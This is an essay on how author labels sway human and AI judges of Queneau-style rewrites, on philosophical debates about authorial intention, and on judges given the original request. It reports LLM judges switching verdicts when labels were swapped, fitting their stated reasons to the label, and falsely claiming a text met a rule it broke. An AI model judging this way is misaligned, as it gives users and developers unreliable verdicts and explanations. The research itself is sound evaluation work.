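Heilig's nonsense was presented without an author, so the models had to judge from the wording alone whether its strangeness had a purpose. Readers usually know who wrote a text, and that knowledge can change their verdict. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, a revised version of *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured this effect in people and language models, using deliberately odd passages.

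### One bus ride in many styles

In *Exercices de style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story 99 times. A young man with a long neck and a strange hat quarrels with another passenger on a crowded bus. Two hours later the narrator sees the young man outside a station, where a friend is telling him to add a button to his overcoat. The versions include a sonnet, a dream, a stream of abuse and one written without the letter "e".

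Every version deliberately departs from ordinary prose, and its title names the departure, so the title works like a request. One is called "Synchysis", which means confused word order. A version that begins "S the in bus, hour rush in the" is correct under that title, but without the title a reader would take it for a corrupted file.

Haverals and Martin chose 30 exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a one-line instruction, such as to rewrite it in a Cockney dialect. Judges saw the name of the style, a short description of it and both versions, and picked the version that matched the style better. The prompt for the model judges also stated that both versions were attempts at that style.

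### True labels and swapped labels

In Study 1, 556 people judged five pairs each, and 13 models judged all 30 pairs three times in each of three conditions. Some judges saw no labels. Others saw true labels, which were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The rest saw the same two labels swapped. These are the shares of verdicts in favour of GPT-4's version:

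| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The last column measures bias. The texts are the same in every condition, so a judge who ignored the labels would score zero. A judge who always picked the version labeled as human would never choose GPT-4's text under true labels and always choose it under swapped ones, which would give a score of 100.

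For scores in between, suppose that a share $b$ of verdicts simply follow the human label, and that GPT-4's version wins a share $q$ of the rest. Then

$$\text{true} = (1-b)\,q, \qquad \text{swapped} = (1-b)\,q + b$$

and the difference is $b$. The results are therefore what we would see if the label alone decided about 34% of the models' verdicts and 14% of the people's. For people, the formula gives $q = 55.4\%$, almost exactly the rate without labels. For models it gives 45.4%, a little below the actual 49.4%.

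The results for individual styles suggest that the label has more influence when the models have no clear preference between the texts. In the 18 styles where the models chose GPT-4's version between 20% and 80% of the time without labels, the bias averaged 46.5 points. In the other 12, where the models largely agreed on a winner, it averaged 16.2. In "Hesitation", GPT-4's narrator barely hesitates, and the models rarely chose that version under any labels.

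All 13 models showed a stronger effect than the people did on average. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Models judging one another's texts

GPT-4's writing might have had some peculiarity that made judges rely on the labels. To check, Haverals and Martin had 14 models write all 30 exercises and then judge every model's versions against Queneau's, which produced 17,596 valid verdicts. The models chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The bias, measured as the difference between the swapped and true conditions, was 25.8 points. It ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points across the 196 combinations of judge and writer.

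Each judge saw the same two texts under true and swapped labels, and the verdict changed in 32.5% of cases. Since the net shift was 25.8 points, about 29% of verdicts must have moved towards the text with the human label and about 3% away from it.

### The same words praised and faulted

The models also gave short reasons for their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 compared Queneau's science fiction version, which uses invented words such as "astrohelicoptering", with GPT-4's, which is set on a space shuttle. With the true labels, it preferred Queneau's and cited the invented words as evidence of world-building. With the labels swapped, it called the same words excessive and preferred GPT-4's more realistic vocabulary, which it had earlier dismissed as superficial.

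GPT-4o mini's assessment of Queneau's Cockney version also changed with the author label. It credited the phonetic spellings with making the passage "vibrant and lively" under his name, but described the same passage as "overly exaggerated and difficult to follow" under an AI label. In Study 1, the models favored GPT-4's Cockney version in 23.1% of verdicts with true labels and 89.7% with swapped labels.

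Either treatment of Cockney or science fiction is defensible, but some of the exercises have rules that anyone can check. One request was to avoid the letter "e", but GPT-4's version contains nine, four of them in French place names such as "Gare Saint-Lazare". Wright's translation has none and replaces the station's name with "Saint-Thingy". The models chose GPT-4's failed version 28.9% of the time with true labels and 63.9% with swapped ones. One of GPT-4o mini's reasons for choosing it falsely credited it with omitting the letter throughout.

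People chose the failed version 18.2% of the time when it had the human label and 38.7% of the time when it didn't. With just over 30 people in each condition, that difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the label made people more lenient.

Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake with a haiku. Queneau's poem has the required lines of five, seven and five syllables, and the version by the model Mistral Nemo has four lines that don't fit the pattern. With true labels, Gemini preferred Queneau's for its imagery and did not mention syllables. With swapped labels, it preferred Mistral Nemo's on the grounds that it kept more closely to the syllable count.

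To see how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin had three language models sort the arguments in 5,846 pairs of reasons into six kinds. Where a judge used the same kind of argument under both sets of labels, they counted how often it changed sides:

| Argument about | Favoured a different text after the swap |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and spelling | 31.4% |
| Keeping a formal rule | 30.1% |
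| Fit with the genre | 28.6% |
| Natural or forced voice | 25.4% |
| Originality | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 9.0% |

For each kind of argument, between 85% and 97% of the reversals favoured whichever text had the human label.

Arguments about originality and clarity seldom changed sides, but whether they appeared often depended on the labels. In 52% of the pairs where originality came up, it did so only under true labels, and in 22% only under swapped ones. For clarity, the figures were 15% and 43%. Queneau's versions are often the stranger ones, so it seems that judges tended to discuss inventiveness when the strangeness was credited to him and readability when it was credited to an AI. We would expect this if a label changes whether a judge reads an oddity as deliberate.

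The models' reasons are weaker evidence than their verdicts, though. The models wrote the reasons after choosing, and may have fitted them to a choice that the label had already settled. At least one argument changed sides in 96% of pairs where the verdict changed, and in about 1% of pairs where it did not. Two people who coded a sample of the reasons also often disagreed on whether a reason mentioned originality. The reasons don't reveal the label's influence, either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges whose verdicts shifted with such labels almost never mentioned the labels.

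### Prejudice, prestige or inference

The judges may be prejudiced against AI writing. They may instead defer to a famous author, since one of the original labels credited a named writer and a translator, while the other credited a piece of software. Or they may be making a reasonable inference, because an odd spelling in a published book is more likely to be deliberate than one in a hurried email.

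Haverals and Martin tested the role of prestige by repeating Study 1 with other labels:

| Labels | True | Swapped | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "Written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| The same neutral labels, with random sampling turned off | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |

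They conclude that the effect depends on the categories "human" and "AI", not on the wording, but the original wording probably contributed too, since the neutral labels removed about a third of the bias. It's unclear which part of the wording mattered, because the neutral labels dropped Queneau's name, GPT-4's name and the word "generated" at once. The models' instructions also credited the original story to Queneau. If the follow-ups kept that line, a judge could still have taken the "human" version for his.

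The project's data record, *Attribution Bias in Literary Style Evaluation* (2026), lists follow-up runs only for models, so we don't know how people would respond to neutral labels. Queneau's fame probably doesn't explain the human participants' bias, which was 13.4 points among the 382 who had never come across his book, nearly the same as for all participants. People also mark down AI-labelled writing when no famous author is involved. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes experiments with thousands of readers in which the penalty held for poetry and prose, and for stories about humans, animals and robots.

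The follow-ups cannot separate prejudice from inference, because every version of the labels still identifies the AI's text. The tie-breaker pattern fits inference, since a sensible judge relies on outside information when the texts don't settle the question. But the models already had the information that both versions were attempts at the style, so the label could add little about whether the oddities were deliberate. It could still indicate the writer's skill, but it would be a poor guide for these texts, because without labels the models split almost evenly and people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions.

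Inference from the author label also doesn't justify the verdicts on the missing letter "e". A judge has good reason to check an AI's attempt carefully, because language models are known to be bad at tasks that involve individual letters, but it should still check a human's attempt.

A better test would label both authors as human and vary the evidence about intention. Researchers could tell judges that one writer chose the odd spellings and the other made them by accident. This information should affect a judge that infers intention, but not one that is only prejudiced against AI.

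Experiments with other labels suggest that prejudice against AI only partly explains why author labels change verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as coming from an unknown source, by 14 points in creative writing and 7 in factual answers. The paper's judges ranked the label "expert" above "human", as deference to prestige would predict. They also ranked the label for a language model above the one for an unknown source, which is hard to explain by dislike of AI.

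In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten LLM judges rated sets of story ideas from 1 to 7, with a label attributing each set either to the judge itself or to "another language model". The sets averaged about 4.9 when attributed to the judge and 4.5 when attributed to another model, regardless of who had actually chosen them. Both labels attribute the work to an AI, so a general prejudice against AI cannot explain the difference.

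### Newer models and other tasks

The preference for human labels may be fading or becoming less uniform. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models score four of his own texts from 0 to 10, changing only the file name, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Compared with a human or neutral name, an AI name lowered the average score by 0.20 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol, but raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Effects on single documents were larger, and Sonnet's average for a book extract varied by as much as 0.85 points between file names.

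These figures can't be compared directly with the 34 points in Study 1. A shift of 0.2 in a score might change the outcome of many close comparisons or none, and a file name is a less noticeable cue than a label above each text. Popov's texts were also ordinary prose, with few oddities that a judge could read as either a choice or a mistake.

Author labels sometimes sway people more than models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to evaluate comments containing logical fallacies. People were more easily fooled by the fallacies when the label named a human writer, while the models' judgments stayed fairly stable.

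### Authorship as a substitute for the request

Haverals and Martin asked their judges only which version matched a named style, so the old dispute in the philosophy of art over whether authorship should matter to a work's value does not apply here. Both versions answered the same request, and swapping the labels did not change that request. A judge whose verdict changed with the labels was therefore relying on the writer's identity instead of comparing the text with the request.

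The experiment changes the labels but keeps the request the same, so it is not a crossed test. A judge that is strongly biased by labels might still correctly reverse its preference if the request changed from Cockney to plain English. The results do show that a judge can rely on a less relevant cue even when it has the request.

Even for an unbiased judge, authorship would be a poor guide to whether a mistake was intended. People make accidental mistakes, and language models make deliberate ones when users ask for them. When developers use a learned evaluator to train a generator, the outputs it scores typically all come from an AI. An accurate author label would therefore be the same for a requested typo and an accidental one, and only the request would distinguish them.

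## Should a work be judged by what its maker intended?

Poems, novels and paintings are usually not made at someone's request. A critic who can't tell whether a strange line is deliberate or a mistake might consider the author's plan instead. Critics and philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether that plan should count in judging the work.

The dispute covers two easily confused tasks, interpreting a work (working out what it means) and evaluating it (deciding how good it is). A critic could use the author's intention for one and not the other. For example, a critic might accept that a pamphlet is ironic because its author meant it to be, and still find the irony weak.

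### The intentional fallacy

The modern debate began in 1946, when the critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley published *The Intentional Fallacy* (reprinted as Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1954). The paper defines intention as the design or plan in the author's mind and argues that it is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work's success.

In "The Intentional Fallacy", Wimsatt and Beardsley accept that poems have designers, but they argue that what causes a poem need not be the standard for judging it. They compare judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, where we demand only that it works.

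They use a dilemma about evidence to argue that the intention is unavailable. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what the poet was trying to do, and the critic need not look elsewhere. If the poet failed, the poem is not adequate evidence of the plan, so the critic has to search outside it for an intention that never took effect.

The dilemma proves less than it seems to. Suppose a poet hides a dead friend's name in the first letters of the lines. The plan succeeds, and anyone can check that the name is there, but most readers will miss it until someone tells them. Outside evidence can therefore help readers see what a poem contains. When a plan fails, letters and drafts can still provide good evidence of it. Authors' intentions are therefore often knowable, and the argument depends mainly on the claim that using them is undesirable.

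Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that a poem belongs to the public, because it consists of language and nobody owns the meanings of words. They also argue that private evidence, such as a poet's known interests, can mislead a critic. Their example is a poem by John Donne in which "moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear, while a trembling of the heavenly spheres is harmless. One critic, who knew that Donne followed the new astronomy, took the moving of the earth to be its orbit around the sun. But Donne describes people reckoning what the movement did and meant, as they would after an event that was over. An earthquake fits this description much better than the earth's smooth, unending orbit.

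Wimsatt and Beardsley allow some biographical evidence. They accept that an author's habitual use of a word can be part of what it means in a poem, though they admit that there is no sharp line between this and private evidence. But they reject settling a poem's meaning by asking its author. T. S. Eliot was still alive when they wrote, so a critic could have asked him whether the mermaids in "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" alluded to a line by Donne. They think his answer would have had nothing to do with the poem, and that the critic should ask whether the allusion makes sense there, even if that question has no certain answer.

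They make an exception for practical messages, which succeed if and only if we correctly infer the sender's intention. A note asking for milk has failed if the reader brings home wine, even if the note was well written.

The sentence about what is available and desirable concerns evaluation. Wimsatt said some twenty years later that it should have covered interpretation too, and Beardsley defended that wider claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* gives the argument that authors don't always manage to say what they mean, so we can't infer that a work means something merely because its author intended it to. In Beardsley's example, a sculptor can't make a statue symbolise human destiny by announcing that it does. Viewers have to be able to find the theme in the statue, as they might if it showed a man in a cage.

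Irony is a problem for this view. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, a pamphlet that seemed to call for harsh measures against a religious minority he belonged to. Many readers took it at face value. The literary critic E. D. Hirsch argued from cases like this that irony depends on the author's intention, because the words alone fit both readings. Beardsley replied that we have no reason to call a work ironic if its author couldn't imagine anyone taking it that way. That is a sensible minimum requirement, but Defoe's pamphlet presumably meets it, and his first readers still couldn't tell from the text which way to take it.

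### Identical objects that seem to be different works

If the object alone determined how a work should be judged, two identical objects would always deserve the same verdict. Several philosophers have looked for counterexamples.

In "Categories of Art" (1970), Kendall Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes a kind of art called guernicas. Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface is moulded like a relief map, rolling in some and jagged in others. People there would see Picasso's canvas as an unusually flat guernica. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints, Walton suggests that they would find it cold, restful or dull, rather than violent and dynamic, as we do. They would notice the flatness, which we take for granted, and ignore the colour patches that we find expressive.

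Walton explains the difference by sorting a work's features relative to a category. A *standard* feature is one that members of the category normally have, such as flatness in paintings. A *variable* feature, such as colour, differs between members. A *contra-standard* feature, such as a motor that makes the canvas twitch, tends to disqualify a work from the category. Cavedon-Taylor, introducing a journal symposium on the paper, states its psychological thesis as follows: the aesthetic properties a work seems to have depend partly on which of its features fall into each group. Titles can set the category, so scrambled word order is standard in Queneau's exercise called "Synchysis" but contra-standard in most other stories.

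That thesis concerns only how things seem, but Walton also holds that some categories are correct for a work, and that the work really has the properties it appears to have when we perceive it in a correct one. Four considerations count towards a category being correct: the work has many of the category's standard features, the work seems better when perceived in it, the artist intended or expected people to perceive the work in it, and the artist's society recognised it. *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton's later reply to three critics, restates the position and still treats these properties as both perceptual and dependent on context. So learning what kind of thing a work is should change how it looks, not just what we say about it.

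Walton's case is a good argument against judging the object with no background, but a weaker one for consulting the artist. Picasso worked in a society that had recognised painting for centuries, so a critic can put *Guernica* in the right category without knowing his plans. Wimsatt and Beardsley already allow critics to use grammars and dictionaries, and they could also allow established categories. This reply works less well for pioneers. When Arnold Schoenberg wrote his first twelve-tone pieces, his society had no such category, and his intention is an obvious reason to hear them as twelve-tone music instead of botched tonal music.

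Walton's flat canvas looks different from its bumpy neighbours, but Arthur Danto's *The Artworld* (1964) imagines two works that look the same. A science library commissions two frescoes, one of Newton's first law of motion and one of the third, and both are a blank rectangle with a horizontal line across it. In the first, the line is the path of a particle that nothing disturbs, and in the second, it is the edge where one mass presses down and another presses up with equal force. Danto argues that looking harder will not reveal the difference, because seeing something as art takes some knowledge of artistic theory and history. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, which looked much like supermarket cartons, had prompted his argument.

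The best reply is that the frescoes are not quite identical, because they have different titles. Wimsatt and Beardsley thought critics should judge Eliot's notes to *The Waste Land* like any other part of the poem, and they could treat a title the same way. But suppose a caretaker screws the title plates to the wrong walls. Someone who went only by the object and its plate would have to say that the frescoes had exchanged subjects, when it seems obvious that the caretaker has made a mistake. So a work's history appears to affect what it represents. This doesn't settle whether history also affects how good the work is, since two frescoes with different subjects could be equally good.

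In *Against Theory*, Knapp and Michaels (1982) imagine a text that may have no maker. Someone walking on a beach finds marks in the sand that spell out the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal". A wave washes in and recedes, leaving the second stanza underneath. The walker could decide that someone made the marks, perhaps the ghost of Wordsworth. If they are an accident, Knapp and Michaels say, they only resemble words.

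They conclude that a text's meaning and its author's intention are the same thing. *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory*, a later essay on the controversy, gives their thesis as "meaning just is what the author intended". They add that critics who try to find the intention first, as a way to find the meaning, are confused, since finding one is already finding the other.

The standard answer, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that even if the beach example shows that marks need an author to mean anything, it doesn't follow that they mean whatever the author wanted. Irvin (2006), in *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning*, gives the example of an author who confuses two vegetables and writes "cauliflower" when she has broccoli in mind. If the intention were the meaning, the word would mean broccoli on that page and she would have made no mistake. Irvin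 compares meaning something to pole vaulting, where a vaulter can plainly intend to clear the bar and still knock it down. Any account of how deliberate departures differ from errors must allow for this kind of failure, which the view that meaning is simply intention rules out.

### The author's aim, the reader's best guess and the best reading

*Actual intentionalists* hold that the author's real intention helps to fix what a work means. Hirsch defended a strict version, in which words that can't have the meaning the author intended have no meaning at all. Irvin points out that if a poet writes "black" but means "green", readers would then have to treat "black" as a meaningless string of letters. Noël Carroll, Robert Stecker and Paisley Livingston defend moderate versions, in which the author's intention settles the meaning if the work can support that intention, and the ordinary conventions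 of language settle it otherwise. Under these versions, the poet's slip means "black".

Carroll points out that when people talk to us, we try to grasp what they mean and usually manage it, and he sees no reason why we couldn't do the same when they write novels. Critics object that a novel is more like a monologue, because the reader can't answer back. Intentionalists reply that even hostile readers rely on what the author meant. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a critic who finds racism in Jules Verne's portrait of Neb, a docile and superstitious Black character in *The Mysterious Island*, has to assume that Verne was not being ironic.

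A moderate intentionalist also needs a test of when an intention has succeeded. Compatibility with the text is too weak a test. Nothing in Agatha Christie's novels rules out that Hercule Poirot is a clever Martian in disguise, but few readers would have accepted this if Christie had announced it. Livingston, who treats an intention as a firm but revisable commitment to a plan, requires the intention to mesh with the work, meaning it must fit a good part of what the work actually does. Stecker requires more, namely that well-informed readers be more likely to grasp the intended meaning than any other the work could bear. The name hidden in the first letters of a poem passes Livingston's test, since every line contributes to it, but could fail Stecker's.

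In 2001 the philosopher Saam Trivedi used a version of the 1946 dilemma against this view. We seem to need to know a work's meaning before we can tell whether the intention succeeded, and by then the intention adds nothing. Stecker answers that many works leave several meanings open, so the intention does add something, and that critics can check whether it fits the work without settling the meaning first. That seems right but incomplete. Irvin asks why we shouldn't then call such a work ambiguous. An author who wanted to rule out one of the meanings could have revised the sentence, and it's odd to give a private wish the same effect as a revision.

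Jerrold Levinson's *hypothetical intentionalism* holds that a work's meaning depends on an informed reader's best hypothesis about what the author intended, rather than on the author's actual intention. The reader may use anything public about the author and the circumstances of the work. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food, and a reader who knows about Swift and English policy in Ireland will conclude that he was attacking callousness towards the poor. On Levinson's view, this makes the essay a satire, even if Swift's private papers showed that he intended something else.

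Carroll finds it perverse to keep a hypothesis about the author's intention after a diary proves it false, if the intention recorded in the diary fits the work well. Levinson replies by distinguishing what the author meant from what the work means. On his view, the diary may settle what the author meant, but the work was a public act, and its meaning is what a suitable audience could reasonably have taken from it. The underlying disagreement is about whether we read literature mainly to understand a person or to understand a text that the person made public.

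Levinson distinguishes an author's *semantic intention*, to convey a certain meaning, from the *categorial intention*, to make a certain kind of thing, such as a lyric poem or a piece of experimental fiction. He holds that an author's actual semantic intentions don't fix what a work means, but that the categorial ones usually do determine what kind of work it is. If a page lists eggs, candles and rope, we need to know whether it is a shopping list or a very short story before we can interpret it. We also need to know this to recognize mistakes. The spelling "tomatos" is a slip on a shopping list, but in a story we might learn something from it about the person who wrote the list.

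Stephen Davies holds a third view, the *value-maximising theory*, which says that a critic should look for the readings that make the work most rewarding, within the limits set by the conventions of its language and the context in which the artist made it. Several readings can qualify, so Davies doesn't need to pick one of the many good interpretations of Franz Kafka's *Metamorphosis* as the correct one. Intended irony counts if it is part of the work's identity. Otherwise, a critic may ignore an intended feature that adds nothing, or find a valuable one that the author never thought of.

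The theory risks turning bad works into masterpieces. Ed Wood's science-fiction film *Plan 9 from Outer Space* (1957) has a reputation as one of the worst films ever made, but it would look brilliant as a postmodern satire of its genre. Davies replies that postmodern satire wasn't available to Wood, so anyone who praises the film on those grounds is praising a different film. But postmodern satire is available now, so if somebody made an equally inept film today, Davies would need another reason to reject the flattering reading.

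Davies also argues that Levinson's view amounts to his own, because a charitable reader will always suppose that the artist intended the best reading the work supports. Levinson's defenders reply that artists may aim for excellence without foreseeing the best reading of their work. These defenders do allow artistic merit to decide between two equally plausible hypotheses. *Artistic interpretation* (Goldman, 2021) accepts that rival interpretations often give priority to different artistic values, and treats the choice between those values as a matter of taste.

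These views disagree about a famous mistake in the Sherlock Holmes stories. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a single war wound but put it in different parts of his body in different stories. Stecker argues against Levinson that the stories therefore describe something impossible, whatever a sensible reader thinks Doyle had in mind. The reply on Levinson's side is that an informed reader knows the stories are realistic, so they recognise a slip and conclude that Watson has a wound somewhere but we don't know where. A critic looking for the most rewarding reading might decide that Watson is an unreliable narrator, but would then have to show that such a trick belongs in detective stories of the 1880s.

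### Does carrying out a plan make a work good?

None of these theories of meaning settles how good a work is, but Carroll connects meaning and value. According to a review of his *On Criticism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a work's value lies exclusively in the artist's success in achieving her intention. On this account, a horror film that accidentally makes its audience laugh has failed, however much they enjoy it. One of his arguments is that audiences should appreciate the work as it is, rather than use it as a prompt for pleasant associations of their own.

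The reviewer objects that if critics are supposed to help people appreciate a work's value, they shouldn't limit people to the value the artist planned. Goldman similarly argues that since many people find unintended value in works, the intentionalist must show that intended value takes priority. Carroll's argument doesn't quite show this, because unintended value need not be a private association, as when a whole audience can see the accidental comedy in a horror film.

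His view also raises the question of how to judge an artist who achieves a worthless aim. Wimsatt and Beardsley argued about this with the art historian Ananda Coomaraswamy, who distinguished whether the artist achieved the intention from whether the work was worth undertaking at all. He thought that only the first question was artistic and that the second was moral. They replied that, by this standard, a murder that goes according to plan is as much an artistic success as a good poem. To tell them apart, a critic has to ask what was worth doing, and Wimsatt and Beardsley saw no reason to leave that question to moralists.

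Fulfilling a poor intention does not make a work good. Suppose a poet sets out to write the dullest possible sonnet about parking regulations and succeeds. The dullness is intended, so it isn't an error or a sign of incompetence, but the intention gives nobody a reason to read the sonnet. A translator's creative shift is also deliberate, and readers may still find it worse than the plain wording it replaced. Deliberate dullness can be worthwhile when it serves something larger, as when a playwright gives a tedious speech to a tedious character. The speech is then worth having because of its role in the play, and the playwright's intention only partly explains its value.

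A defender of Carroll could say that an achievement means doing something worth doing, so a perfect execution of a trivial plan earns little credit. This reply is reasonable, but the critic then needs a standard for the worth of plans, which the artist's intention can't supply. Goethe had already advised critics to ask what the author set out to do, whether the plan was sensible, and how far the author carried it out. Wimsatt and Beardsley complain that romantic theories of art leave out the second question.

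The maker's intention still matters when we give credit to a person. A photographer who blurs a background on purpose has shown a skill that a photographer with shaky hands has not, even if the two prints are equally beautiful. Someone hiring a photographer should care about that difference, but someone choosing a print might not.

### Failed attempts and films that are good because they are bad

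Mag Uidhir (2010), in *Failed-Art and Failed Art-Theory*, argues that some botched works are not art at all, though most people would call a botched painting bad art. He begins with attempts in general. In an attempt, a person acts in the hope of achieving a goal in a certain manner, and the attempt succeeds only if the goal comes about in that manner. It can therefore fail even when the person gets the result they wanted.

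Mag Uidhir's example is a bluff in poker. A player bets a large sum so that the opponent will read the bet as a sign of a strong hand and fold. If the opponent sees through the bluff and calls, the bluff is a simple failure in his terms. But the opponent might ignore the sum and fold because they take the clumsy way the player pushed the chips forward as a sign of strength. The player wins the hand, but the bluff has still failed, and Mag Uidhir calls this a complex failure.

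He defines art as the product of a successful attempt of a certain kind, and leaves the kind for other theories to specify. The makers don't need the concept of art, so a water pot from a culture without galleries can qualify. He then imagines that he tries to paint a realistic portrait of his aunt Jane and produces an irregular blob. The blob accidentally has striking aesthetic properties, which he doesn't notice. If art must get such properties from a successful attempt, the blob is a complex failure that people could easily mistake for art.

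A critic who praised the blob as a bold abstraction would be right that the picture is striking, but would be crediting the painter with a choice he didn't make. Mag Uidhir adds that the painter could later adopt the blob as his own work, but that this would be a new attempt.

Mag Uidhir's account conflicts with some well-known definitions of art. On Levinson's definition, a thing is art if someone seriously intends it to be regarded as a work of art, so an attempt to make art can hardly fail. Stecker's definition includes any artefact that serves one of art's functions excellently, whether or not its maker intended it to, so the blob might well qualify. Mag Uidhir concludes that these definitions are false, because they make success and failure irrelevant to whether something is art. But one could also argue that if the blob gives its viewers everything a good abstract painting gives them,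 refusing to call it art does not make it less appealing.

John Dyck and Matt Johnson think that failure can even be the source of a work's appeal. Their main example is *The Room* (2003), a drama about jealousy that Tommy Wiseau wrote, directed, produced and starred in. The plot doesn't make sense, the characters keep throwing a football during conversations, and large audiences have gone to midnight screenings for years. Dyck, in The Philosophers' Magazine, distinguishes such films from camp, where the makers are in on the joke, and from guilty pleasures, which do exactly what their makers intended.

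Dyck and Johnson argue that the failures in *The Room* make it bizarre, and that this bizarreness has positive aesthetic value even though the film is an artistic failure. *Bad art is bad. And bad things aren't good*, an Aesthetics for Birds blog post on their joint paper, summarises the argument. Artistic value, in their sense, comes from the maker's success in conceiving and executing a work. Aesthetic value is broader, and a sunset can have it. The film's artistic failures can therefore make it aesthetically better without contradiction. Dyck and Johnson reject the rival explanation, that audiences enjoy laughing at incompetence, because most incompetent films are merely boring.

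Their solution separates the object from the achievement, but intention can still matter to the object's value. Dyck says that the strangeness of *The Room* is more mesmerising than that of David Lynch's films because nobody intended or noticed it, whereas Lynch's viewers can trust that there is some order underneath. We can imagine, in the spirit of Danto, that Lynch had shot *The Room* frame for frame as a deliberate exercise. His film would presumably have more artistic value and less of the special aesthetic value that Dyck describes, although every frame would be the same. A sunset's beauty doesn't depend on anyone's plans in this way. So either the value of unintended strangeness is not purely aesthetic, or aesthetic value sometimes depends on how a thing came about.

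Wiseau has since said that he meant *The Room* as a comedy. Many people don't believe him, and he had an obvious motive for saying it once audiences were laughing. A maker's stated aim is evidence of the actual aim, but it is weaker evidence when the maker states it after seeing how people react. In *What is wrong with failed art?*, Andrzejewski and Bertinetto, who also discuss the film, note that a work can also fail artistically because it fails aesthetically, as when a painter aims at beauty and the colours turn out muddy.

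### What each position would have a judge consult

The table applies each position to a poem with an odd spelling. The last column extends most of the positions slightly beyond their original scope, since Levinson and Davies were writing about meaning, not faults.

| Position | What the judge consults | The spelling is a fault unless |
|---|---|---|
| Wimsatt and Beardsley | The object, read by the public conventions of its language | it works in the poem |
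| Walton | The object and its correct category | poems of that kind make it effective |
| Carroll, Stecker and Livingston | The maker's aim, where the object can support it | the poet meant it and the poem bears it out |
| Levinson | An informed reader's best guess at the aim, and the category the maker intended | that reader would take it as deliberate |
| Davies | The object in its context, on its most rewarding readings | the poem is better if we read it as deliberate |

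A request to an AI system differs from the intentions in this debate because it comes from the user rather than the maker, exists before the work does, and is on record. The objection that the aim is unavailable therefore doesn't apply when the judge can read the request. The objection that the aim is undesirable as a standard is also weak when the judge's task is to decide whether users got what they asked for. Even Wimsatt and Beardsley accept that practical messages, such as requests, succeed only if the recipient works out what the sender wanted. A judge can consult the request without taking a view on whether Picasso's plans matter to *Guernica*, but still has to interpret it, since a user who writes "make it hideous" could be joking.

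## Showing the judge what was asked for

Giving a judge the request should reduce both false penalties and false credit, but only if the judge uses it. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues measured how much difference such information makes by giving the same judges the same outputs on seven public benchmarks, with and without the material each output had to respect. This material was a source document for some tasks and the user's instruction for others.

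### Judging with and without the source

In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant found three relevant passages and answered that it could not give an estimate from them. A judge that saw only this answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When the same judge could also see the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

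In the cleanest comparison, Kumar and colleagues tested judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge with the document did far better than the most expensive judge without it, which cost 10 to 17 times as much.

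Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. On news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 80% of the correct sentences. With the article, it flagged 31%, but it also found slightly fewer of the real errors. The source doesn't always help. In translations from English, it lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian.

### Feedback from a judge that lacks the instruction

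Kumar and colleagues next let language models revise their answers using the judge's complaints. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. One IFEval prompt asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, without any commas. The models' first answers met 84% of the constraints, and one round of revision changed that as follows:

| What the model received | Constraints met after revision |
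|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| A program's exact list of failed constraints | 90% |

The uninformed judge's complaints led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken when there were no complaints. Of the 331 broken constraints, 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons. In the other 185 cases, the judge had complained about something that met the constraint. With the itinerary, for example, a judge that doesn't know about the ban on commas could ask for commas, and a model that followed its advice would break the rule. The damage grew with repeated feedback. On a subset of 300 answers, three rounds cut the share of constraints met from 85% to 68%.

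Most judges in real use see the user's request, but they may not see requirements a developer put in the system prompt. To simulate this, the researchers removed every requirement about format, length and wording from the request before showing it to the judge. Revising in response to this judge's complaints lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points, while revising without complaints raised it by about 6. If a developer uses the system prompt to request childish spelling, a judge that sees only the user's question could do similar harm.

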